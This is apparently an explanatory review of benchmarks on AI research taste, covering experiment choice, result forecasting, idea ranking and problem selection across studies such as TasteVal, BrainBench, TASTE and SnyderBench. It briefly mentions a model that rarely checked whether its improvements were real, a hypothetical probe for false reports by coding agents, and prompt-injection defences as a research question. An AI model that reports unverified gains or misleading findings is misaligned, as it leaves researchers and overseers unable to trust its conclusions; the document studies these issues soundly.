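Neither the models nor the experts invented a new component, but their submissions differed in how far they departed from published work. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0, with web access, sort the 540 model submissions under four labels. A "Tuned" submission follows an existing recipe. A "Composed" one combines published components in a way nobody has published. A "Modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "Invented" one contains a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs also found nothing Invented. The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

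As models improved, their work came to resemble the experts'. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs above it. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model produced more than one Modified submission in 30. On problems of this size, good experimental taste seems to consist largely of knowing which published techniques to combine and in what order to try them.

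Bigger problems may require new ideas, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further gains depend on them. Owen and Bye's results give the warning some support, since their agents recovered so little of the gain from a technique that people had invented. However, an expert with 40 GPU hours might also have failed to invent it, and TasteVal has no task on which the experts invented something and the models did not.

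### When nobody supplies the score

Scoring a TasteVal task typically takes less than ten minutes and adds little noise, and the validation data closely resemble the test data. Most research problems lack these advantages, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the results may therefore overstate the models' ability.

To find out by how much, they wrote "messy" variants of four of the tasks, in which the Researcher had no validation data or scoring rule and knew only that someone would score the submission somehow. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The figures also understate how well the models did relative to the experts, who had worked with the scoring rule and would presumably have done somewhat worse without it.

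When the score was hidden, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on held-out training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good stand-in for an unknown measure is similar to how alignment researchers pick a proxy, and the newer model was better at it. Both models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so there is no evidence that progress between models is slower when the score is hidden, though a comparison of only two models is also little evidence that it is equally fast.

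Even in the messy variants, somebody else had already chosen a correct measure. Models do worse when they have to choose the measure themselves. On a benchmark of 25 machine learning problems from the company Synthetic Sciences, agents had 12 hours and access to H100s to devise both their experiments and their evaluation metrics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell short of the target. In a test published in November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. That failure matters for alignment because, in both of Anthropic's studies, people had to build the evaluation before the agents could start.

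Skill at raising a known score may not carry over to such work. In a discussion of TASTE (Baig et al.), one co-author distinguishes taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research, and doubts that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark carries over easily to others. If it did, the co-author argues, models would already be much stronger than they are.

### Designs that people judge

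*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a political science test that evaluates experimental design by comparing proposals, without a score. Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic read summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics, and each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in that field. Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. Among other things, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question.

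GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which can't show whether the policy or some other difference between the states caused the result. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected, such as an election decided by a handful of votes. From January 2026 on, almost all the leading models from the two companies beat Snyder's published designs.

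The timing is close to TasteVal's break, and the subject is very different. But writing a proposal is easier than carrying out a study. Snyder had to find data and make the design work, while the models only had to persuade a reader that their designs would work. On TasteVal, by contrast, a bad idea wastes GPU hours and lowers the score.

The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* adds some evidence from everyday AI research. Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the next step a model proposed with the one the human researcher had taken. Opus 4.7's proposal was judged better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These judgments are again opinions, so they are weaker evidence than TasteVal's measured outcomes, but the sessions were real work that nobody had designed as a test.

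### Whether this is taste

Jaffe and Sherburn claim to measure only experimental taste, not the choice of problems, and every TasteVal run begins with a problem that someone else has chosen. Readers easily overlook this limit. Hall and Myers, for example, summarise the finding as a doubling every three months in AI's ability to direct its own research. The difference matters because, in their own results, the models that beat Snyder on design mostly failed to beat him on the choice of question.

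OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a biology benchmark, defines research taste differently, as the chains of judgment calls that shape an analysis, such as deciding which questions the data can support and when to revise the plan. By that definition, a model could have excellent taste without proposing an experiment.

Choosing experiments well is part of research judgment even when the goal is to raise a number, which answers the more basic complaint that TasteVal measures metric optimisation rather than taste. The tasks do fit what frmsaul calls number-go-up work, but the Researcher still has to decide what to run before knowing whether it will work, and gets only a few dozen attempts. Mechanical search does badly under those conditions, as o1's score of 0.07 suggests.

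The complaint is stronger when applied to interpreting results. TasteVal rewards a correct conclusion only if it leads to a higher score. Fable 5.1 scored above the experts' baseline even though it rarely checked whether its improvements were real. That carelessness does little harm when the goal is a score, because the hidden test set filters out false improvements at the end. But the goal of much alignment research is the conclusion itself. The invented team's three weeks of small gains with its probe would have counted as progress on TasteVal, although the probe was detecting the wrong thing.

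## Predicting which experiments and ideas will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this saves computing time for experiments whose results are in doubt. Forecasting is also easier to score than most other parts of research judgment, because running the experiment shows whether the forecast was right, however good the reasoning behind it seemed.

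Even a mediocre forecaster would help a team that can try only one of two ideas. A coin toss would pick the better idea half the time. A forecaster that matched the best trained models on pairs of AI research ideas would pick it about 77% of the time, just by reading two descriptions.

### Real and altered neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a benchmark built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning an increase into a decrease. The task is to pick the real abstract. The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time, while 15 language models averaged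 81.4%. Counting only the answers from experts in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the item raised human accuracy to just 66.2%.

The models did not answer a question. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it)

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and a wide gap in perplexity counted as confidence. Models were right more often when the gap was wide. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods too. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result, because the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on literature that excluded the test items also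 beat the experts.

This ability seems to come from absorbing statistical patterns in a literature too large for anyone to read. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that models don't need to process text as people do. The correlation between how difficult items were for the models and for the experts was only 0.15. Luo and colleagues note that combining the two sets of judgments works better than using either alone.

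But BrainBench gives more help than a working researcher gets, because scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, and the wording may hint at it.

### Pairs of AI research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench too easy, since even a small model can score above 80%. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they designed a test with no results in the text. They collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. A language model summarised each method without its results, and the forecaster had to predict which one did better on more of the benchmarks. Students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers. At least one method in every pair appeared after June 2024, the training data cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

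Without further training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that searched for related papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45% to 54%, so the data contained no shortcut that any model could learn. GPT-4.1 scored only 48% when trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

The 52% is hard to interpret because the test presented every pair to each model twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Guessing independently each time would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%. An untrained model at 52% may therefore have some ability to predict which methods work, but lose points by being inconsistent.

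Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) also judged 45 of the pairs. Five people judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. The best expert on each topic, identified with hindsight, would have got 27. The sample is too small to show how far ahead the system is, but it gives no sign that the experts' combined vote is better than chance. Unlike the system, the experts were often misled when the more mathematical of two ideas was the worse one.

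Wen and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in the system. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely changed its accuracy, but the system slightly favoured longer and more specialised ideas. They also tested it on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with a standard method it was meant to beat, and the system was right about 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the standard method could also have scored well, so this is weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas.

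### Smaller models and narrower fields

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that the skill doesn't require a large model. Its dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards, and the task is to pick which idea in each pair did better on a named benchmark. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to train on modest hardware, from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. Inconsistent answers again counted as wrong, so random guessing would score 25%.

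This was not quite a test of foresight, because the training and test ideas came from the same years and a model could do well partly by recognising which techniques were newer. Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the best small model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the best small model scored 67.5%, well above untrained GPT-4.1 but below the system trained on pairs of that kind, which scored 77%. Much of the skill seems to be knowledge of what has worked in a particular field.

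The explanations were weaker than the answers. The version that did best on both outside tests had learned to give shorter and shorter reasons, and it often justified a choice on the grounds that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues got more coherent explanations from another version, which was slightly less accurate on those tests. A team could use such a model to decide what to try first, but would learn little from it about why an idea should work.

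### Expert reviewers before and after the experiment

The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' test came from a Stanford project that followed research ideas from proposal to result. In the first stage, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) asked 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas for each of the same topics, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

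The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10, but gave both about the same overall score. Most of the researchers came up with their ideas on the spot and on average placed them around the top 43% of their past ideas, so the human ideas were not their best work.

In the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 other researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing the source of the idea. The overall scores fell for both groups, but much further for the AI ideas:

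| Source of idea | Before execution | After execution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (24 ideas) | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human (19 ideas) | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Effectiveness scores followed the same pattern, falling by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas.

Some of the AI proposals were impractical. One called for a dataset that does not exist. Six called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers or other experts. Reviewers had liked this, but the researchers who carried out the proposals used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas does not change the main result. A more general reason is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, whereas reviewers of a finished paper could see whether it had. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the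 earlier reviewers had overlooked.

Scores for the AI ideas fell 1.35 points more than scores for the human ideas. Of this difference, 0.79 is the lead that reviewers gave the AI ideas at the start, and 0.56 is the lead that the human ideas held at the end. The final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. More than half of the difference therefore comes from an early preference for AI ideas that the experiments did not bear out. These results don't fully support the conclusion that AI ideas are worse than they look and human ideas are about as good as they look. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, and the study has not been repeated with a current one.

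The correlation between an idea's overall score before execution and its score after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With so few ideas these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that an expert's rating of a proposal is a very poor predictor of how the project will turn out. Reviewers had also barely agreed with one another in the first stage. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in two and used one half's scores to identify the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement and novelty scores and hardly at all with feasibility scores.

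Text alone can also mislead a judge about which version of the same idea is better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and giving the judge access to related literature did not solve the problem.

So people's ability to forecast results from a description can't justify relying on human judgment. But these studies tested a narrow form of foresight. Reading a stranger's proposal for half an hour is different from choosing among one's own ideas after years in a field, while being able to look at early results and change course.

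### Forecasting the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal's experiments to test forecasts made partway through a project. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of the tasks. For each experiment, they gave a model the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores, then asked it to predict the new score.

An error of 0.01 may be large on one task and trivial on another, so Jaffe and Sherburn scaled each error by how much the scores had been moving:

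scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run

If scores had typically changed by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a forecast that missed by 0.01 would have a scaled error of 0.5. Capping each error at 2 kept a few wild guesses from dominating the average.

A forecaster can use simple rules without understanding the experiment. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Noise between training runs keeps any forecaster's error above zero. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate this noise, and found that even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have an error of 0.211.

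Models have closed half the gap between an error of 0.608 and one of 0.211, which implies a current error of about 0.41. Measured from the better of the two simple rules, they have closed about 43%. The error has been falling by roughly 0.05 a year. On the fitted curve, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. That date depends on the curve's assumption that models will eventually forecast as well as the noise allows.

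This progress is slow compared with the main benchmark, where the leading models' efficiency has recently doubled every three months. The two measures use different scales, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, the best model overtook the human experts at choosing experiments when forecasts were only about halfway to the limit. Apparently, a researcher can choose experiments well without knowing what scores they will get, as long as running them takes few resources. No humans took the forecasting test, so it is unknown whether they would predict these scores better.

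### Agents that rank their own ideas

In all of these tests, somebody else supplied the experiments. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) had agents propose their own, forecast the results and say which were most worth pursuing. The agents started from seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, recent enough that there was little follow-up work to copy. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read every paper and proposed five small experiments inspired by it, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents.

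For every experiment, the agent set a threshold in advance, such as an improvement of at least five percentage points. It then gave the probability that the result would pass and ranked its five experiments. Another AI agent tried to carry out all 415, including those ranked last, on one GPU with a 45-minute limit. A backup agent stepped in when it failed, and between them they completed 412. Running every experiment matters because researchers normally never find out how the ideas they rejected would have turned out.

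Three models then judged the completed work. They considered an experiment sound if it followed the plan and produced valid evidence, and they rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two models had separately searched for earlier work that answered the same question. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. But the new experiments were often just obvious next steps that nobody had published yet. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of its correctness argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

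The agents' forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based only on the pass rate on the other papers. Kanke measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while using only the pass rate would have scored 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well, so the agents' reading of code and literature had not measurably improved their forecasts.

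The rankings were weaker. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because simply taking the experiment the agent wrote down first did almost as well. The top-ranked experiment beat that rule by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. Top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

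Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first. The first experiment appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. Agents' first choices also passed more often than their last choices (47% against 29%). Most first choices still failed to reach their thresholds, so the agents were not simply choosing safe experiments.

These findings depend on the judgment of other models. Two of the three judges were also among the models that proposed experiments, and all three rated an experiment's value after seeing how it had turned out. Kanke tested the judges by planting a defect in each of ten completed experiments, and they caught eight. This is some evidence that they can judge an experiment's soundness, but not its value, which has no known answer to check against. The agents also knew that every experiment would run whatever they said, so they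 had little reason to think hard about the ranking. Nobody gave the same papers to human researchers, who might rank their own ideas no better.

### Knowing what a result is worth

Forecasting skill can save a researcher time, but the most predictable experiment is rarely the most useful. If a good forecaster gives an experiment a 95% chance of passing, running it yields on average 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit when the chances are even. In discussing BrainBench, Luo and colleagues note that a result a model predicted with high confidence may be only a small advance, while a study that contradicts the prediction could expose an error in the literature or lead to a breakthrough. A laboratory that used such a model only to pick likely successes would miss those studies.

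To judge whether a result is important, a researcher has to know what people would believe or do differently depending on the outcome. A result can be hard to predict and still be unimportant. For example, nobody can predict which of two random starting points will produce a slightly better model, but the answer usually changes nothing.

A forecast of whether an experiment will pass its threshold may not predict what the experiment will show. In Kanke's study, four of the agents' experiments tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four found evidence that they do, but three had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. A perfect forecaster would have given the fourth a low probability of passing, even though it supported the same conclusion as the others. Reviewers also learned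 something about the hypothesis from half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, usually that it was wrong.

Developers could train models to forecast which methods will work because thousands of papers record which method won. No comparable record shows which results mattered. The nearest substitutes are expert preferences and later citations, which measure other people's opinions. In the invented probe project, the leader correctly predicted that the probe would do well on code and worse elsewhere. A model trained on past results might have made the same prediction and still reported the 94% as the finding.

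## Choosing problems and judging which findings matter

No experiment shows whether a problem was worth choosing. A team that spends a year on one question never sees what it would have found by spending that year on another, and the value of its findings may depend on how AI develops later. The invented team could test whether its probe worked, but not whether false reports from coding agents were the right thing to worry about.

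People score this kind of judgment using one of three proxies: what experts prefer, what researchers go on to publish, or what later papers cite.

Experts can say which ideas they prefer before anyone does the work, and they can consider importance directly, but they tend to prefer what they know. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A model that predicted these ratings perfectly would reproduce both preferences.

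Publications show which problems researchers chose to spend months on. But those choices depend partly on funding and fashion, and publications don't show the good directions that nobody pursued. Citations show that other people noticed a finding and perhaps used it. Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the research, and take years to build up. In alignment, a flawed method for detecting deception could collect citations for years before anyone encountered a model deceptive enough to expose the flaw.

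### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

TASTE, published in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, whose projects last four months. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. One of these questions concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The question is what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but, after release, let through attacks very different from those in the test set. For each of 45 such questions, Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals of roughly 250 words.

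Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

When working alone, a researcher preferred the same one of two proposals as researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

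The table shows how often a preference matched those of outside researchers, depending on how confident its owner was:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussing them; discussion alone didn't help. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not produce the same gain, so the conversations seem to have contributed something, perhaps partly by helping people see when to be less sure.

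For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs. A single researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of them, so the benchmark depends heavily on one person's taste.

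The estimate of how well other people would do uses a score for each proposal, drawn from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. The proposal with the higher score matched that answer 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues' summary also gives a figure of 83% for a stricter comparison, which uses only outsiders who had scored both proposals. Only 50 of the pairs could be compared this way.

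The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and Kimi K3 scored 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so TASTE can't rank the models, and most of their scores are statistically indistinguishable from chance (50%). General ability did not guarantee a good score. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, although it had done about as well as the human experts on TasteVal.

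### Why the models disagreed with the researchers

Some errors have little to do with research. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models that shifted most still tended to score lower.

The models also gave too much weight to the question. Researchers and models alike had instructions to judge the ideas themselves and ignore how well each one answered its question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied on which answered it better. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by 17 points on average. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the pairs that shared one.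 Hiding the questions raised its accuracy on the shared-question pairs to 47% but lowered it on the others to 61%, so Fable 5 also lost some useful context.

A third difference concerns novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. So the models could apparently recognise the newer idea but gave its newness no weight, which may be easier to correct than an inability to see what is new. It is unclear whether the researchers were right to favour novelty, and the scientists in Evans's study tended to disfavour it.

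Readers of the study objected that the researchers could talk to each other but the models could not. A co-author, replying for Baig and colleagues, accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader thought neither side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. The labels are also noisy, so even a model with excellent judgment would not score 100%.

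An informal trial avoided some of these problems by using a real decision. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an earlier AI system, chose the two they liked best and entered them in the first round of selection for the fellowship. The selectors did not notice that AI had written them. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. This counts against both the AI system and the people who picked those two proposals.

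### Good designs for less interesting questions

On SnyderBench, the political science test, Hall and Myers had graders judge the choice of question separately from the design. Graders compared a model's proposal with Snyder's and picked the one that would teach political scientists more about an important question in American politics, assuming nobody yet knew the answer. The recent models that beat Snyder on design mostly lost to him on choice of question.

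In *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design. But no OpenAI model won more than half on the choice of question, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse there than some less capable models. Only Claude Fable 5.1's questions clearly beat Snyder's. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that better designs and better questions don't come from the same improvement in the models.

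The comparison was hard for the models. The human entries were highly cited papers, and so represented the most successful questions of a long career, but nobody selected the best of the 15 entries each model wrote.

The measure also has a problem, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful target in a field like politics, or whether people value a question partly because a human asked it. The second suggestion fits the experiment poorly, since graders did not know who had written which proposal. Disagreement alone can't explain the result either, because the models would have won about half the time if graders had chosen at random. Some of the graders, perhaps mainly the language models among them, must have tended to pick Snyder's questions.

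### Matching what researchers went on to publish

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers later published, rather than asking for opinions. The team gave six models the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, and the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. The comparison set was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. The main results come from groups of 300 proposals each.

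The first comparison concerns what each side read:

overlap = number of works cited by both documents / number of works cited by either

If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and share 10, the overlap is 10/50, or 0.2. The score pairs each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, then combines the two averages. Zhong and colleagues made the same comparison among the 2026 papers to find the human level. The models averaged about 26% of that level.

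For the second comparison, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked whether any proposal matched a human paper under each heading, with rarer kinds of match counting for more. The models' proposals averaged only 18% of the human level on this measure. No group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

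Models matched people's research more closely in broad directions than in specific ideas. In research on automating science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced proposals that started from assigned topics and could draw on one another. These covered most of the tasks and methods that people worked on, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach.

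Their own breakdown makes this less certain. Approaches are more specific than problems, so human papers also match one another less often on approach. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper, and 4.0% shared an approach. With assigned topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 1.8% of the papers on problem and 0.1% on approach, which is 6% of the human level for problems and even less for approaches. Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level on both. Some of the gap comes from comparing 300 proposals with thousands of papers, but when the team enlarged some groups to match the number of papers, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

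Matching human papers is also a doubtful sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Their review is therefore better evidence about taste than the matching scores are. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. The scores run from 0 to 100:

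| | 2026 papers | AI proposals that matched a paper | AI proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals lower than the matched ones, especially on expected success, which suggests that the unmatched proposals weren't good ideas that people had overlooked. But the published papers had an advantage on expected success, because researchers tend to write up the projects that worked. Reviewers also attributed 86% of the AI proposals to AI, so the blinding largely failed, although they attributed 39% of the human papers to AI too. None of the six models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late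 2026.

### Choosing the next step

Once a project has results, choosing what to do next is a narrower problem. Trehan and Chopra showed eight models the goal and findings of a machine learning paper with two possible next directions, one that the paper's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. They used 80 pairs across 19 papers and showed each pair in both orders. The models picked the authors' direction in both orders between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They picked the other direction in both orders between 15.0% and 36.2% of the time.

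In a small trial with ten people, 61.1% of choices matched the authors' recommendation. Each person saw the options in only one order, so chance was 50% and the figure isn't comparable with the models'. Still, it suggests the authors' choice was far from obvious. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the same alternative, which looks more like a shared taste than random error. When the models disagreed with the authors, they often chose to test a result at larger scale or in more settings.

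Trehan and Chopra, with good reason, do not treat the authors' direction as the correct answer. A rule that picks the option closer in wording to the rest of the paper would agree with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models. A model can therefore agree with the authors by recognising what sounds like their paper, without judging what is worth doing next.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests whether models can reconstruct a paper's experiments. Each model sees only the main finding from each of four AI safety papers and gets up to 64 guesses at the experiments that supported or extended it. Together, seven models recovered all eight hidden items from one paper but only two of the seven hidden items from another. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers. The hidden experiments are one good plan among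 many, so a model with a different good plan would score badly. The test also measures only planning, because someone has already chosen the problem and found the main result.

### Predicting and learning from citations

TastyBench, from 2025, tests whether models can foresee which findings other researchers will take up. Its creators ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement learning for language models, by how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months. They fitted a straight line to each paper's record:

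citations after *t* months = *a* + *b* × *t*

Citation velocity, the slope *b*, is the number of new citations per month. A language model reduced each paper to its core idea, and a judge model compared the ideas in pairs to rank them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective, and longer summaries of the methods did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the papers' full introductions and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, but authors write those sections after they know their results. No human researchers did the task, so these scores can't show whether the models were worse than people.

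Citations can also serve as training data. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong et al., 2026) treats the ability to recognise ideas that will have a large impact as something a model can learn from the citation record. This appeals to developers because the record is enormous and needs no expert raters, but a model trained on it may learn what attracts attention. In the invented probe project, a paper announcing a detector that is right 94% of the time would probably have gathered more citations than one explaining why the detector fails on summaries, and training on citations would then teach a model to report the wrong finding.

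Developers can train on expert ratings instead. Evans describes a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, that learned from the scientists' ratings and then predicted them up to 27% better than leading models did. So ordinary training can close at least some of the gap between models and expert opinion. What a model learns from the ratings may still be shallow. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past scores, the models often picked up simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of the reasons a project would matter.

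### Judging arguments

In conceptual alignment work, the case for a problem often rests on an argument about how future AI systems will behave, so choosing problems involves judging such arguments. Models are better at this than their TASTE scores might suggest. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into a score where 0 is random guessing. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

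The largest component, with 60% of the weight, is LMCA, a set of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and experts' ratings. The other two components measure whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another and whether it can reason about unusual decision problems, such as cooperating with copies of itself. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision-problem questions correctly.

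The problem with expert preference also affects LMCA, since one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. However, when several people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other well compared with how well people and models agreed. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

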